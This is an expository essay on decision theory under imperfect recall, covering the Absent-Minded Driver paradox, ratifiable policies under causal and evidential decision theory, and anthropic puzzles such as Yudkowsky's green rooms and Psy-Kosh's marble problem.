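Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox, for three reasons. At an exit, the driver can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other. He knows that whatever reasoning leads him to a decision at one exit would lead him to the same decision at the other. And because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out.

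He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed and ask which act is better now. If he has planned to continue with probability 2/3, his credence that this is the first exit is 3/5. Leaving pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues at the first exit, he goes on to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. If he continues at the second exit, he gets 1. So continuing is worth

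3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Neither act is better than the other, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it would not want to deviate from it at any single decision. For the driver, continuing with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy. If he expected to continue more often than that, he would be more likely to be at the second exit and would rather leave. If he expected to continue less often, he would rather continue. The plan of leaving with probability 5/9 is not ratifiable, since a driver who expects to follow it values leaving at about 1.23 and continuing at about 2.15.

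An indifferent driver has no reason to depart from the plan, but at the exit he also has no reason to continue with probability exactly 2/3, since he calculates that leaving for certain is just as good. The reason to choose 2/3 comes from the planning stage, where Aumann and his co-authors say the coordination has to happen.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this way of reasoning in their original paper, crediting discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson. They called it the "modified multiself" approach, because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self who takes the other self's behaviour as given. They accepted that this approach removes the inconsistency, but not that it was the only reasonable approach.

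### Piccione and Rubinstein's answer

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply to several critics. They find the assumptions of Aumann and his co-authors plausible but see no compelling reason to adopt them. Those critics had said that a driver could control his choice at another exit only by some mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process convinces him that changing his mind now is a one-off and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. The challenge is fair, and it is essentially the dispute between EDT and CDT. A follower of CDT can accept that his two choices are related, as long as he thinks the relation is not causal and so shouldn't affect his decision.

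They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver has no coin, because being rational doesn't guarantee him a randomizing device. Aumann, Hart and Perry challenged them to describe an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. They reply that the barber paradox has no such scenario either, because nobody can produce a barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves.

They offer one new scenario, in which the driver can control his later behaviour. At each exit a computer program works out his rational policy. He can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a stated probability, r, at this exit and any later one. If the original program continues with probability 2/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r². For every r between 0 and 2/3, this is more than the 1.6 he expects from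 typing Y, even though it seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever r is. He would be content to type Y for every r only if the original program left the highway with probability 5/9.

This scenario is less damaging than it looks, because the N key gives the driver a new option, which changes the best plan. When r is 1/3, a driver who always types Y has an ex ante expected payoff of 4/3, whereas one who types N a quarter of the time has an expected payoff of 1.375. The replacement program acts as a crude memory, since it is already running at the second exit only if he installed it at the first. His wish to type N is therefore at least partly consistent with the best plan for the new problem.

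### Other responses

Joseph Halpern proposed that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume he is at the first exit. He then faces the same problem as in the bar and reaches the same answer. One possible justification is that he would have changed his plan at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change it now, this must be the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that he should then also draw an inference when he doesn't want to change the plan, and in that case he could be at the second exit.

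Pierpaolo Battigalli took a position between controlling one act and controlling everything that follows. On his view, an agent who reconsiders can change her present act and what she would do in situations that her original plan would never have led to. The driver's plan might lead him to either exit, so he can change only his present act, and he has no reason to abandon the plan. Barton Lipman described a driver who assumes that he will follow any newly chosen policy from now on, which again gives a 5/9 probability of leaving. Lipman denied that there is one true way to model an agent with imperfect recall, and Piccione and Rubinstein agreed.

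Adam Grove and Halpern also noticed that the driver values his journey at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, although he was certain to reach one. The value rises because he is now averaging over exits instead of journeys. The disastrous journey contains one exit, while the journeys to his home and the motel contain two each, so the better outcomes get more weight. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) make a similar point about a passenger who makes no decisions. They conclude that with absent-mindedness, probabilities may change even without new information. If a car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, the chance that it leaves at the first is 1/2, but only a third of the occasions when a passenger is at an exit belong to journeys that end at the first.

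Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reply that the driver does learn something. They divide his journey into two periods. If he leaves at the first exit, he spends the second period on the road to the disastrous area. When he sees an exit, he can rule out being on that road, much as Beauty, in Milano's treatment, can rule out on waking that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. His credence that he is at the first exit then becomes 1/(1 + p) by ordinary conditionalization, which is the thirder's figure.

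They then let him choose p at the exit, on the understanding that the same p applies at both exits and also determines his credences. His expected payoff is

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They conclude that he should plan in the bar to continue with probability 2/3 if he won't be able to change the plan later, but should continue with probability 0.53 if he decides on the road. In their view this is consistent, because he has new evidence on the road. It also means that he can't rationally commit himself to either plan, because he would come to regret the first and already thinks the second is worse.

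Schwarz reached the same number in 2015 by combining EDT with thirding. A driver who combines them counts the second exit twice, like the Beauty who was too willing to bet on tails. Milano and Perea say their answer doesn't depend on EDT. But the expression above equals 2V(p)/(1 + p), so on the road the driver maximizes the value of the whole policy multiplied by 2/(1 + p), which favours leaving early. Someone who made the journey many times would average 1.28 with Milano and Perea's policy and 1.33 with the plan from the bar.

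Milano and Perea support their answer with a Dutch book argument. A bookie offers the driver a bet in the bar on whether he will avoid the disastrous area, and another at every exit. They prove that he is safe from a sure loss only if his odds on avoiding it double when he sees an exit. This is a good argument for their updating rule but not for p = 0.53, because a driver who continues with probability 2/3 is also safe. His odds are 2 to 1 in the bar and, as a thirder, 4 to 1 at an exit.

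### Why the best plan is always ratifiable

The two values of 1.6 match because of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in every decision problem of this kind, an agent following the ex ante optimal policy never expects to gain by changing only her present act. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the result as a theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with *generalized thirding*. Under generalized thirding, an agent's credence that she is at a particular point is the probability of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of times she faces a situation she can't distinguish from her current one.

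The proof starts from a small change to the policy. Suppose that whenever the agent faces a certain situation, she becomes slightly more likely to choose act A and slightly less likely to choose act B, by an amount ε. If she might face the situation at several points, the change affects her behaviour at each of them. When ε is very small, the chance that it affects what she does at two points in the same course of events is of order ε² and can be ignored. So she can add up the effects one point at a time, as if she followed the old policy everywhere else. At each point, the effect on the ex ante value is

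ε × (probability of reaching the point) × (value of A there − value of B there).

CDT also compares A and B while holding the rest of her behaviour fixed. With generalized thirding, her credences in the points are proportional to the probabilities of reaching them. If N is the expected number of times she faces the situation, the effects therefore add up to

change in ex ante value ≈ ε × N × (CDT value of A − CDT value of B).

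If her policy sometimes prescribes B although CDT favours A, moving a little probability from B to A would raise the policy's ex ante value, so the policy is not optimal. An optimal policy therefore never prescribes an act that CDT would reject.

If the driver continues slightly more often, he gains 2 per unit of added probability at the first exit, which he always reaches, because continuing there is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0. At the second exit he loses 3 per unit, but he reaches it with probability 2/3, so his expected loss is 2 per unit, which cancels the gain.

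This result covers more cases than Vincent Conitzer's theorem about additive games, which doesn't apply to the driver because his first choice affects whether he makes a second. But its guarantee is weaker. In additive games, a thirder who follows CDT is sure to get the highest expected payout, while here she only knows that the best policy is among those she could stably follow. Tewolde and colleagues credit the general result to Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer, who later asked with Cooper whether it extends to cases with predictors.

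### Evidential decision theory and double halving

Tewolde and colleagues give a parallel result for EDT that uses *generalized double halving*, which extends the double halfer's rule to any problem of this kind. The agent rules out every course of events in which she never faces her present situation, and gives no extra weight to those in which she faces it more than once. The driver always reaches at least one exit, so seeing an exit rules nothing out. If he continues with probability 2/3, his credences are still 1/3 for ending up in the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel.

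If he follows EDT, he assumes that he makes the same choice at both exits. The expected payoff he calculates on the road is therefore 4p − 3p², as in the bar, and he continues with probability 2/3. More generally, an agent's choice in a situation can't affect whether she faces it at least once. So her choice affects only the courses of events in which she faces it, and she gives these the same relative weights as she did ex ante. If the rest of her policy stays fixed, the policy that looks best when she faces the situation is the one that looked best beforehand. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable in this sense too.

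Piccione and Rubinstein defined both ways of forming beliefs in 1997 but had no firm view about which was right. They warned that a halfer who considers one bet at a time could lose money, a weakness Hitchcock exploited in 2004.

As with Beauty's bets, the other two combinations of beliefs and decision theory do not match the plan.

| | Continues with probability | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
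| Double halfer, EDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, CDT | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirder, EDT | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The halfer in the third row splits the probability of each journey that reaches both exits equally between them. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3, he gives the first exit credence 2/3 instead of 3/5. He then values continuing at 1.67 and leaving at 1.33, so he departs from the plan. He would keep to a plan only if it had him continue with probability 0.74.

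### Ratifiable policies that do badly

The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can be stuck with a poor policy that no single change would improve. Suppose that at each exit someone offers the absent-minded driver a bed at an inn, worth 1.5. Always accepting is the best policy and is worth 1.5 ex ante. But if he expects to refuse and to continue with probability 2/3, he values both leaving and continuing at 1.6, so he turns down the inn each time. That policy is worth only 1.33 ex ante. Both policies are ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

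A driver who follows EDT with double halving takes the bed, because he compares whole policies for the exits. This is the same as comparing policies ex ante when he has only one kind of situation to plan for, but with two he can go wrong too. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent first chooses Left, Centre or Right. If she chooses Left, she faces the same choice again without knowing it is the second time. She may later have to choose between X and Y. She gets 5 for Left, then Right, then X, and 1 for going Right at once and then choosing Y. Otherwise she gets 0.

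The best policy, worth 5/4, is to choose Left and Right with probability 1/2 each and then X. "Centre, and X if the later choice arises" is worth 0, but it is ratifiable under CDT because a single departure from Centre can't produce both a Left and a Right. It isn't ratifiable under EDT, since the agent can change how she randomizes at both choices together. "Right, then Y" is worth only 1 but is ratifiable under both theories. To do better, she would have to change both her first choice and her later one, and under EDT her choice is evidence only about other choices in the same situation.

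### How hard such policies are to find

Finding the driver's best plan takes one line of calculus, but larger problems with imperfect recall can be much harder. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given ex ante value is *NP-hard*, even when the agent has only one kind of situation to plan for and no course of events is more than three steps long. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time becoming unmanageable as the cases get larger. An agent with perfect recall could find the best policy quickly.

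Ratifiable policies under CDT with thirding are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the policies at which no small adjustment brings an improvement proportional to its size. An agent can therefore look for one by repeatedly adjusting her policy in whichever direction improves it fastest. She may end up with a policy that is worse than the best one available, like the driver who refuses the inn.

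*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a sequel by Tewolde and others, compares the three kinds of policy for a single agent. In the table, high precision means the permitted error may be exponentially small relative to the size of the problem, and moderate precision means it shrinks only polynomially.

| Policy | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
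| Ratifiable, EDT with double halving | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Ratifiable, CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS is a class of problems that can be solved by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring solution, though this may take very many steps. CLS is a smaller class for searches like the walker's, in which the steps can be any size. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The upper limits on difficulty in the EDT row apply when the number of acts available in each situation is fixed. If this number is not fixed, the 2023 results make it unlikely that even moderate precision can be achieved in polynomial time.

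Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer CDT with thirding, at least for some purposes. It may be a reason for an agent with limited time, but it doesn't show that the policy she finds is any good. They have software agents in mind, which may forget by design. One example is a driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a serious error, but isn't allowed to store information about how well the human drives, for privacy reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) continues this line of work with algorithms and benchmarks for problems in which forgetting is unavoidable, including cases of absent-mindedness.

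### A driver who is not formally absent-minded

All these results assume that both exits belong to a single decision situation, which the driver can face twice on the same journey. Itzhak Gilboa argued in 1997 that nobody should model a decision this way. He replaced the driver with two agents who have the same goals. Chance decides which of them will act at the first exit, and the other acts at the second if the car gets that far. Each agent acts at most once, without knowing which exit he has been given.

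In *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch (2025) develops this idea by separating the driver's story from its usual formal model. In his framework, each way that chance might turn out has its own decision tree. The driver's uncertainty about which exit he is at becomes uncertainty about which tree he is in. No course of events takes him through the same situation twice, so the story no longer involves absent-mindedness in the formal sense.

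In this version, ordinary conditionalization gives the thirder's credences. Suppose the other agent continues with probability 2/3. Before the journey, an agent has a 1/2 chance of acting at the first exit and a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance of acting at the second. He has a 1/6 chance of never acting, because the other agent may leave at the first exit. When he finds himself at an exit, he rules out this last case, and his credence that he is at the first exit becomes 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 3/5. Leaving and continuing are again worth 1.6 each.

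Piccione and Rubinstein object that no driver would think of himself as two people, each equally likely to go first. They add that Gilboa rules out by definition the possibility that the driver controls what he does at a later exit, which was the point in dispute. The two agents can also follow different policies, which the driver can't. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues goes first, so their expected payoff is 2. To recover the driver's problem, Gilboa has to add the requirement that both agents follow the same policy.

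## Twenty copies in green and red rooms

In a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2009, copies of a single agent make the same choice at the same time, whereas the absent-minded driver makes his two choices one after the other. The agent goes to sleep knowing that a coin toss will determine where twenty copies of her wake up. If it lands heads, 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. An experimenter then asks each copy in a green room whether she agrees to a deal that gives $1 to every copy in a green room and takes $3 from every copy in a red one. The deal goes ahead only if all the copies he asks agree. The agent cares equally about all twenty copies, so she wants the largest total payoff.

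After heads, the deal is worth 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 to the copies as a group. After tails it is worth 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Judged before the toss, agreeing is therefore worth

½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20,

and she plans to refuse. Then she wakes in a green room. Nine times as many copies see green after heads as after tails, so her credence in heads rises to 0.9, and agreeing now seems to be worth

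0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

Thirders and Lewisian halfers both accept 0.9, because there are twenty copies whichever way the coin lands. They disagree about Sleeping Beauty because she wakes more often after tails. Only a double halfer keeps a credence of 1/2, reasoning that some copy sees green either way.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that he had counted the green copies twice, once in the credence and once in the money. To test this, he tried the puzzle on an agent who cares only about how many paperclips exist. The deal now creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Its expected value is −1 paperclip before the toss and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 after the agent sees a green room, so the conflict remains.

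His "coin" was a digit of π that the agent hadn't looked up. With a quantum coin, an agent who believes that both outcomes happen in different branches of the universe could say that −$20 is just the average across branches that all exist. She can't say that here, because a digit of π is the same in every branch.

### Twenty people and a bucket of marbles

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, posed a version of the problem without copies. Twenty people meet and discuss their strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, another holds 2 green and 18 red, and a coin toss determines which one they use. Each person draws a marble without showing it to the others. Everyone with a green marble then has to accept or refuse the same deal as before, which pays $1 for each green marble and takes away $3 for each red one.

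Suppose one of the twenty, Alice, knows who she is, where she is and what time it is. When she draws green, she conditionalizes in the ordinary way on an event that had a probability of 1/2, and her credence in the mostly green bucket becomes 0.9. If she assumes that the others with green marbles will answer as she does, accepting seems to be worth $5.60 to the group, although they all agreed beforehand that it was worth −$20. So the conflict arises even without copies, memory loss or any doubt about who one is. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, and agreed that anyone who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green.

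The two figures are consistent once we include the rounds in which Alice draws red. She has no say in those rounds, but the people with green marbles reason as she would have.

| Alice's marble | Probability | Her credence in the mostly green bucket | Value of the deal if everyone asked accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1/2 | 0.9 | +$5.60 |
| Red | 1/2 | 0.1 | −$45.60 |
| Average | | | −$20 |

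If the group always accepts over 100 rounds, it can expect to gain a total of $280 in the roughly 50 rounds in which Alice draws green and lose a total of $2,280 in the others. The same holds for each of the other nineteen. The no-spillover assumption fails here because the policy Alice shares with the others affects payoffs in rounds where she doesn't draw green.

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong discussion, uses a version with ten people who want to raise money for charity. If a coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, is a "decider". If it lands tails, nine are. If the deciders all say yes, the charity gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. Before the coin is tossed, saying yes has an expected value of $550, so they should plan to say no. But someone who learns that she is a decider is 90% confident of tails,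 and saying yes then seems to be worth $910.

A commenter there argues that the $910 is false because there is a 50% chance that the one misled person is in charge. That is the right way to assess the group's policy, but it doesn't show an error in the decider's calculation. If everyone always says yes, the charity receives an average of $910 in the rounds where a given person is a decider and $190 in the rounds where she isn't.

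### Refusing to update

Yudkowsky's first suggestion was that the agent should not treat waking in a green room as evidence. Her credence then stays at 1/2, so she values the deal at −$20 in the green room too and keeps to her plan. This is the double halfer's credence combined with EDT, the pairing that also kept the absent-minded driver to his plan.

He was reluctant to adopt this in general because of *Boltzmann brains*, which form briefly from the random motions of particles, complete with false memories. Some theories of the universe imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains. An agent who can't use her own existence and experiences as evidence seems unable to conclude that she isn't one of them. An updateless agent can reply that she doesn't need to settle the question. Hardly anything depends on what a Boltzmann brain decides, so the best policy is the one that works well for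 ordinary brains.

A more practical difficulty is that a credence of 1/2 would lead Alice to turn down a good bet. Suppose that after she draws a green marble, someone offers her a private bet that wins her $1 if the bucket is mostly green and loses her $3 if it is mostly red. Nobody else's answer affects the bet. Before the draw, a plan to take it whenever she draws green has an expected value of 0.45 × $1 − 0.05 × $3 = $0.30. After drawing green, if her credence that the bucket is mostly green is 0.9, she values the bet at $0.60 and takes it. If her credence is 1/2, she values it at −$1 and declines.

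At least in the marble version, Alice should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, and a repair that changes her credence is a mistake. But she doesn't have to let that credence settle her answer to the joint deal. An updateless agent takes the private bet and refuses the joint deal because the best policy ex ante includes both choices, and she can be 90% confident throughout.

### What unanimity does to a follower of CDT

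So far Alice has reasoned as if she chose the whole group's answer. Under CDT she controls only her own answer and treats everyone else's as fixed. If she expects the others with green marbles to refuse, the deal won't happen whatever she says, and both answers are worth $0. If she is sure that the others will accept, her answer decides whether the deal happens, and accepting is worth $5.60.

In neither case has she changed her mind since before the draw. Suppose she was already sure then that the others would accept. If she also accepts, the group's expected result is −$20. If she refuses whenever her marble is green, she blocks the deal only in the rounds where it is worth $5.60 on average, so the expected result falls to −$22.80. If she had planned only her own answer, she would therefore have planned to accept. Refusing looked best when everyone accepting, at −$20, was compared with everyone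 refusing, but under CDT nobody in the room has that choice.

This gives some support to Radford Neal, who disputes in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* that standard probability and decision theory go wrong here. He is responding to Ape in the coat, a writer who gave up standard probability theory to resolve the puzzle. But the consistency doesn't help the group much, because "everyone refuses" and "everyone accepts" are both ratifiable for people who follow CDT, and accepting loses $20 a round.

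If Alice is unsure what the others will do, she has more reason to refuse. Suppose each of them accepts independently with probability y. After heads there are 17 others to persuade, and after tails only one, so accepting is worth

0.9 × y¹⁷ × $12 − 0.1 × y × $52.

At y = 0.99 this is $3.96, but it is negative for any y between 0 and about 0.955. The deal loses money when two people have green marbles, and two people are much more likely to all agree than eighteen are.

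Yudkowsky suggested adding a penalty: all twenty lose $50 if their answers conflict. He thought this would help CDT agents coordinate, as they presumably could in a game where everyone gets $10 if all say yes, loses $5 if all say no and loses $50 if they disagree. With the penalty, the values for someone who has drawn green are as follows.

| | The others accept | The others refuse |
|---|---|---|
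| She accepts | +$5.60 | −$1,000 |
| She refuses | −$1,000 | $0 |

She now has a strong reason to match the others, whatever they answer. If the group agreed beforehand to refuse and she trusts the others to do so, she will refuse too. But if they have to find a common answer after drawing, each person with a green marble will judge joint acceptance to be $5.60 better than joint refusal. In Yudkowsky's simpler game, saying yes is the better joint answer both before and after. Here the draw reverses the ranking, so the penalty leads people to give whatever answer they expect from the others, good or bad.

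The unanimity rule also makes joint refusal stable. If a single acceptance were enough, someone who expected everybody else to refuse would accept, because she could bring about a deal worth $5.60. Always refusing would no longer be the best plan either. If everyone with a green marble accepts with probability 4.5%, the chance that at least one person accepts is 56% when eighteen people have green marbles but only 9% when two do. This policy is worth about $1.09 ex ante and is ratifiable under CDT with a credence of 0.9. With a credence of 1/2, a follower of CDT would always refuse and get nothing.

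Now suppose the experimenter picks one person at random from those with green marbles and follows her answer alone. Alice doesn't know whether he has picked her. Her answer counts with probability 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so under CDT accepting is worth

0.9 × 1/18 × $12 − 0.1 × 1/2 × $52 = −$2,

and she refuses whatever she expects from the others. If she learned that he had picked her, this would be evidence for tails that exactly cancels the evidence from her marble. Her credence would return to 1/2 and the deal would be worth −$20 to her.

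### Counting only one's share

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky in conversation that each copy should count only her share of the responsibility for a joint decision. A copy in a green room would be 1/18 responsible for the result after heads and 1/2 responsible after tails. She keeps her credence of 0.9 and calculates

0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2,

which is the same sum as in the case where one person's answer counts. For the paperclips, it gives 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1.

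Both results have the same sign as the original plan because two factors cancel. If an outcome puts N copies in green rooms, seeing green multiplies the weight of that outcome by N, and taking a 1/N share divides the payoff by N. The result is the ex ante value of the deal divided by 10, the expected number of copies in green rooms. So −$20 becomes −$2, and −1 paperclip becomes −0.1.

Yudkowsky didn't like the idea, and it does seem like an accounting device. In discussions of a similar proposal for the absent-minded driver, a critic pointed out that the shares don't have to be equal. One could give all the responsibility to the first decision-maker, or to the last, and the total would be the same as long as the shares add up to 1. A share also doesn't measure what anyone causes. If seventeen others have accepted under the unanimity rule, the eighteenth can stop the entire deal by refusing,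 even though her share is only one eighteenth. If she follows EDT, her acceptance is also evidence for the entire deal.

The shares are therefore hard to justify except by the fact that they reproduce the plan. Their one advantage over refusing to update is that Alice can keep her credence of 0.9 and still take the private bet, because her share of a decision she makes alone is 1.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

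Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision without first settling the agent's credences. An agent's bets depend on her credences, her decision theory and, Armstrong adds, how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision. He therefore uses only the probabilities that an outsider would give to each course of events, such as 1/2 for a fair coin landing heads, the agent's goals, and the fact that her copies make the same decision she does.

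One of Armstrong's principles is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self has different preferences or won't remember the commitment. Another is that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. The second principle covers cases with no earlier self to make a plan, such as when a machine creates one or two copies of Beauty from nothing. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back while she makes her decision. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, because the memories contain nothing relevant to the decision.

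He applies these principles to a coupon that Beauty can buy each time she wakes and that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much she should pay depends on her goals. If all the money goes to a cause she supports, buying at price x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about the average gain of her copies, the gain from tails counts only once, so she should pay up to £1/2.

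| What she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause that isn't about her, such as paperclips | £2/3 |
| The total well-being of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average well-being of her copies | £1/2 |
| Only herself, meaning this particular body | £2/3 |
| Only herself, meaning whoever has her present state of mind | £1/2 |

A thirder who follows CDT would pay the first price and a halfer who follows CDT would pay the second, although no agent in the table uses a credence of 1/3 or 2/3. For the selfish agents, Armstrong needs a third principle, that agents should make the same decision in any two problems with the same possible joint decisions and payoffs. He admits that a follower of CDT could object to this principle because it seems to build in evidential reasoning.

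The average also depends on who else she counts. If she includes one outsider whom the bet doesn't affect, her limit rises to £4/7, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. Under the SSA, Beauty's credence in tails was likewise 4/7 when she added one more waking to her reference class. Armstrong regards the two problems as the same, and suggests that a reference class corresponds to the people an agent cares about.

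In the green rooms, copies who care about the total and copies who care about the average make the same decision. There are twenty copies however the coin lands, so the deal is worth −$20 in total and −$1 on average. A copy who cares only about her own money decides differently. Once she knows her room is green, she wants to accept whatever her credence in heads, because she gains $1 either way. Before she saw the colour, she wanted everyone to refuse, because she had an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $3. She changes her mind because she has learned that someone else will bear the cost, which has little to do with updating on her existence.

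Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness seem to lead to different decisions here. If the agent values one particular body, and still considers the outcomes in which that body is in a red room, the deal is worth −$1 and she refuses. If she values whoever is in her present state of mind, she accepts, because that person is in a green room in every outcome. Armstrong thinks selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so.

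His principles for identical copies don't cover Psy-Kosh's twenty people, so he proposes *anthropic decision theory* for them. It is based on *linkings*, which are restrictions on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For identical agents, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" isn't, because they would still decide alike if they believed it. An agent who follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then chooses the act with the highest expected value, given the linking and the outsider's probabilities.

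If the people with green marbles all follow this theory, they can assume that their answers are linked and will be the same. Each of them then compares −$20 with $0 and refuses, which confirms the assumption. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure gains, not as a claim about ideal rationality. It doesn't help Alice if the others follow CDT, because they won't make that assumption. When agents want different things, the theory also needs an agreed way to divide the gains, but Psy-Kosh's players don't need one because they all care about the same total.

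### DiGiovanni's defence of accepting

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends the agent that all these repairs are meant to correct. She treats her own existence and situation as evidence, follows EDT, and accepts the deal in the green room. Her best-known problem is Briggs's pair of bets, on which Beauty is sure to lose money.

DiGiovanni argues that Beauty should commit on Sunday, if she can, to taking only the first bet, because she has no new evidence yet and can see that taking both bets loses money. If she can't or doesn't commit, she wakes up believing that tails is likely enough to make the second bet worthwhile, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it. EDT recommends the best act available to her, and although taking both bets loses money, she is no longer choosing between combinations of bets. By the same reasoning, the agent with twenty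 copies should commit to refusing the deal if she can do so before the toss, but a copy who wakes in a green room without that commitment should accept.

He accepts that an agent who commits herself in advance doesn't act on her updated beliefs, and expects critics to ask in what sense she still holds them. He answers that beliefs guide a choice only when there is a choice to make, and a commitment removes it. Some people hold as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal ex ante. He replies that the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He doesn't claim to refute them, but he thinks a Dutch book was supposed to show more than a disagreement between them and people who update.

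DiGiovanni's disagreement with Armstrong is easy to see in the paperclip version of the puzzle, because selfishness plays no part in it. Suppose a machine has just created the copies in their rooms, so none of them ever faced the toss in advance. Armstrong's principle about irrelevant history implies that they should refuse, as an earlier self would have planned. DiGiovanni's view implies that they should accept, because they have no earlier self whose losses could concern them. His view is most appealing in this case. It is less convincing for Psy-Kosh's players, who were in the same room an hour earlier, agreed that accepting was a bad idea and still want what they wanted then.

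DiGiovanni's case about belief is stronger. If followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should not update, then someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her opinion about a coin to fit both what she thinks about rational choice and how altruistic she is. He calls this bizarrely ad hoc, and says he can think of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values like this. The marble example supports him, because Alice's evidence about the bucket is the same whether she is generous or selfish.

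He adds that refusing to update doesn't always match the plan. Conitzer's coloured rooms were one example, and DiGiovanni offers another. Ten people close their eyes. If a fair coin lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and if it lands tails, on all ten. Each person in a red jacket may take a bet that pays her $5 after heads and costs her $1 after tails. Suppose she cares only about her own winnings. If she doesn't treat the jacket as evidence, she values the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2 and takes it. But before the toss, a plan to take it is worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25. If she does update, her credence in heads is 1/11, the bet is worth about −$0.45, and she refuses. This is evidence against keeping one's credence at 1/2 as a general fix. It doesn't affect an updateless agent, who would refuse the bet because the plan was to refuse it.

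Critics also accuse agents who update and follow EDT of double counting, as Beauty did with her bets on tails. In Paul Christiano's example, which DiGiovanni discusses, a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that some mathematical claim is true. An agent who began with a credence of 1/2 is 99% confident after reading the report, and it seems she should bet with that confidence. But suppose many copies of her have similar calculators, and she wants to maximize their total winnings. 99 times as many copies see this report if the claim is true as if it is false, and under EDT she counts all their bets along with her own. The odds at which she bets therefore rise from 99:1 to (99 × 99):1, as if she were 99.99% confident.

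DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong in principle with considering both how likely a world is and how many people in it will decide as the agent does. A commenter compares this to mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red before blue and another adds it after, but that doesn't mean red should go in twice. DiGiovanni replies that the comparison assumes a shared aim of making choices that are optimal ex ante, and he doesn't have that aim. In his view, an updating rule and EDT aren't two recipes for the same thing, because the first is used to work out what the world is like and the second to decide what to do about it.

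### Would such agents choose to become updateless?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects in the comments that agents of this kind would change themselves. An agent who expects her later self to act against her present preferences may not want to bind that self to a particular act, because the later self will know more or have more computing power. She would do better to make herself updateless and give up selfish goals that her later selves wouldn't share. If most agents did this, almost everyone in the future would have stopped updating in DiGiovanni's sense. Dai finds it strange that a way of forming beliefs could be correct if nearly everybody has good reason to abandon it.

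DiGiovanni agrees that she should become updateless, but only relative to the credences she has when she makes the change, which already reflect everything she has learned, including who and where she is. An agent who expects to face the green rooms tomorrow should therefore change herself today. A copy who is already in a green room and hasn't made this change would start from a credence of 0.9 and still accept. If most future agents don't update, that is because their predecessors bound them not to, and DiGiovanni says that no predecessor has bound him.

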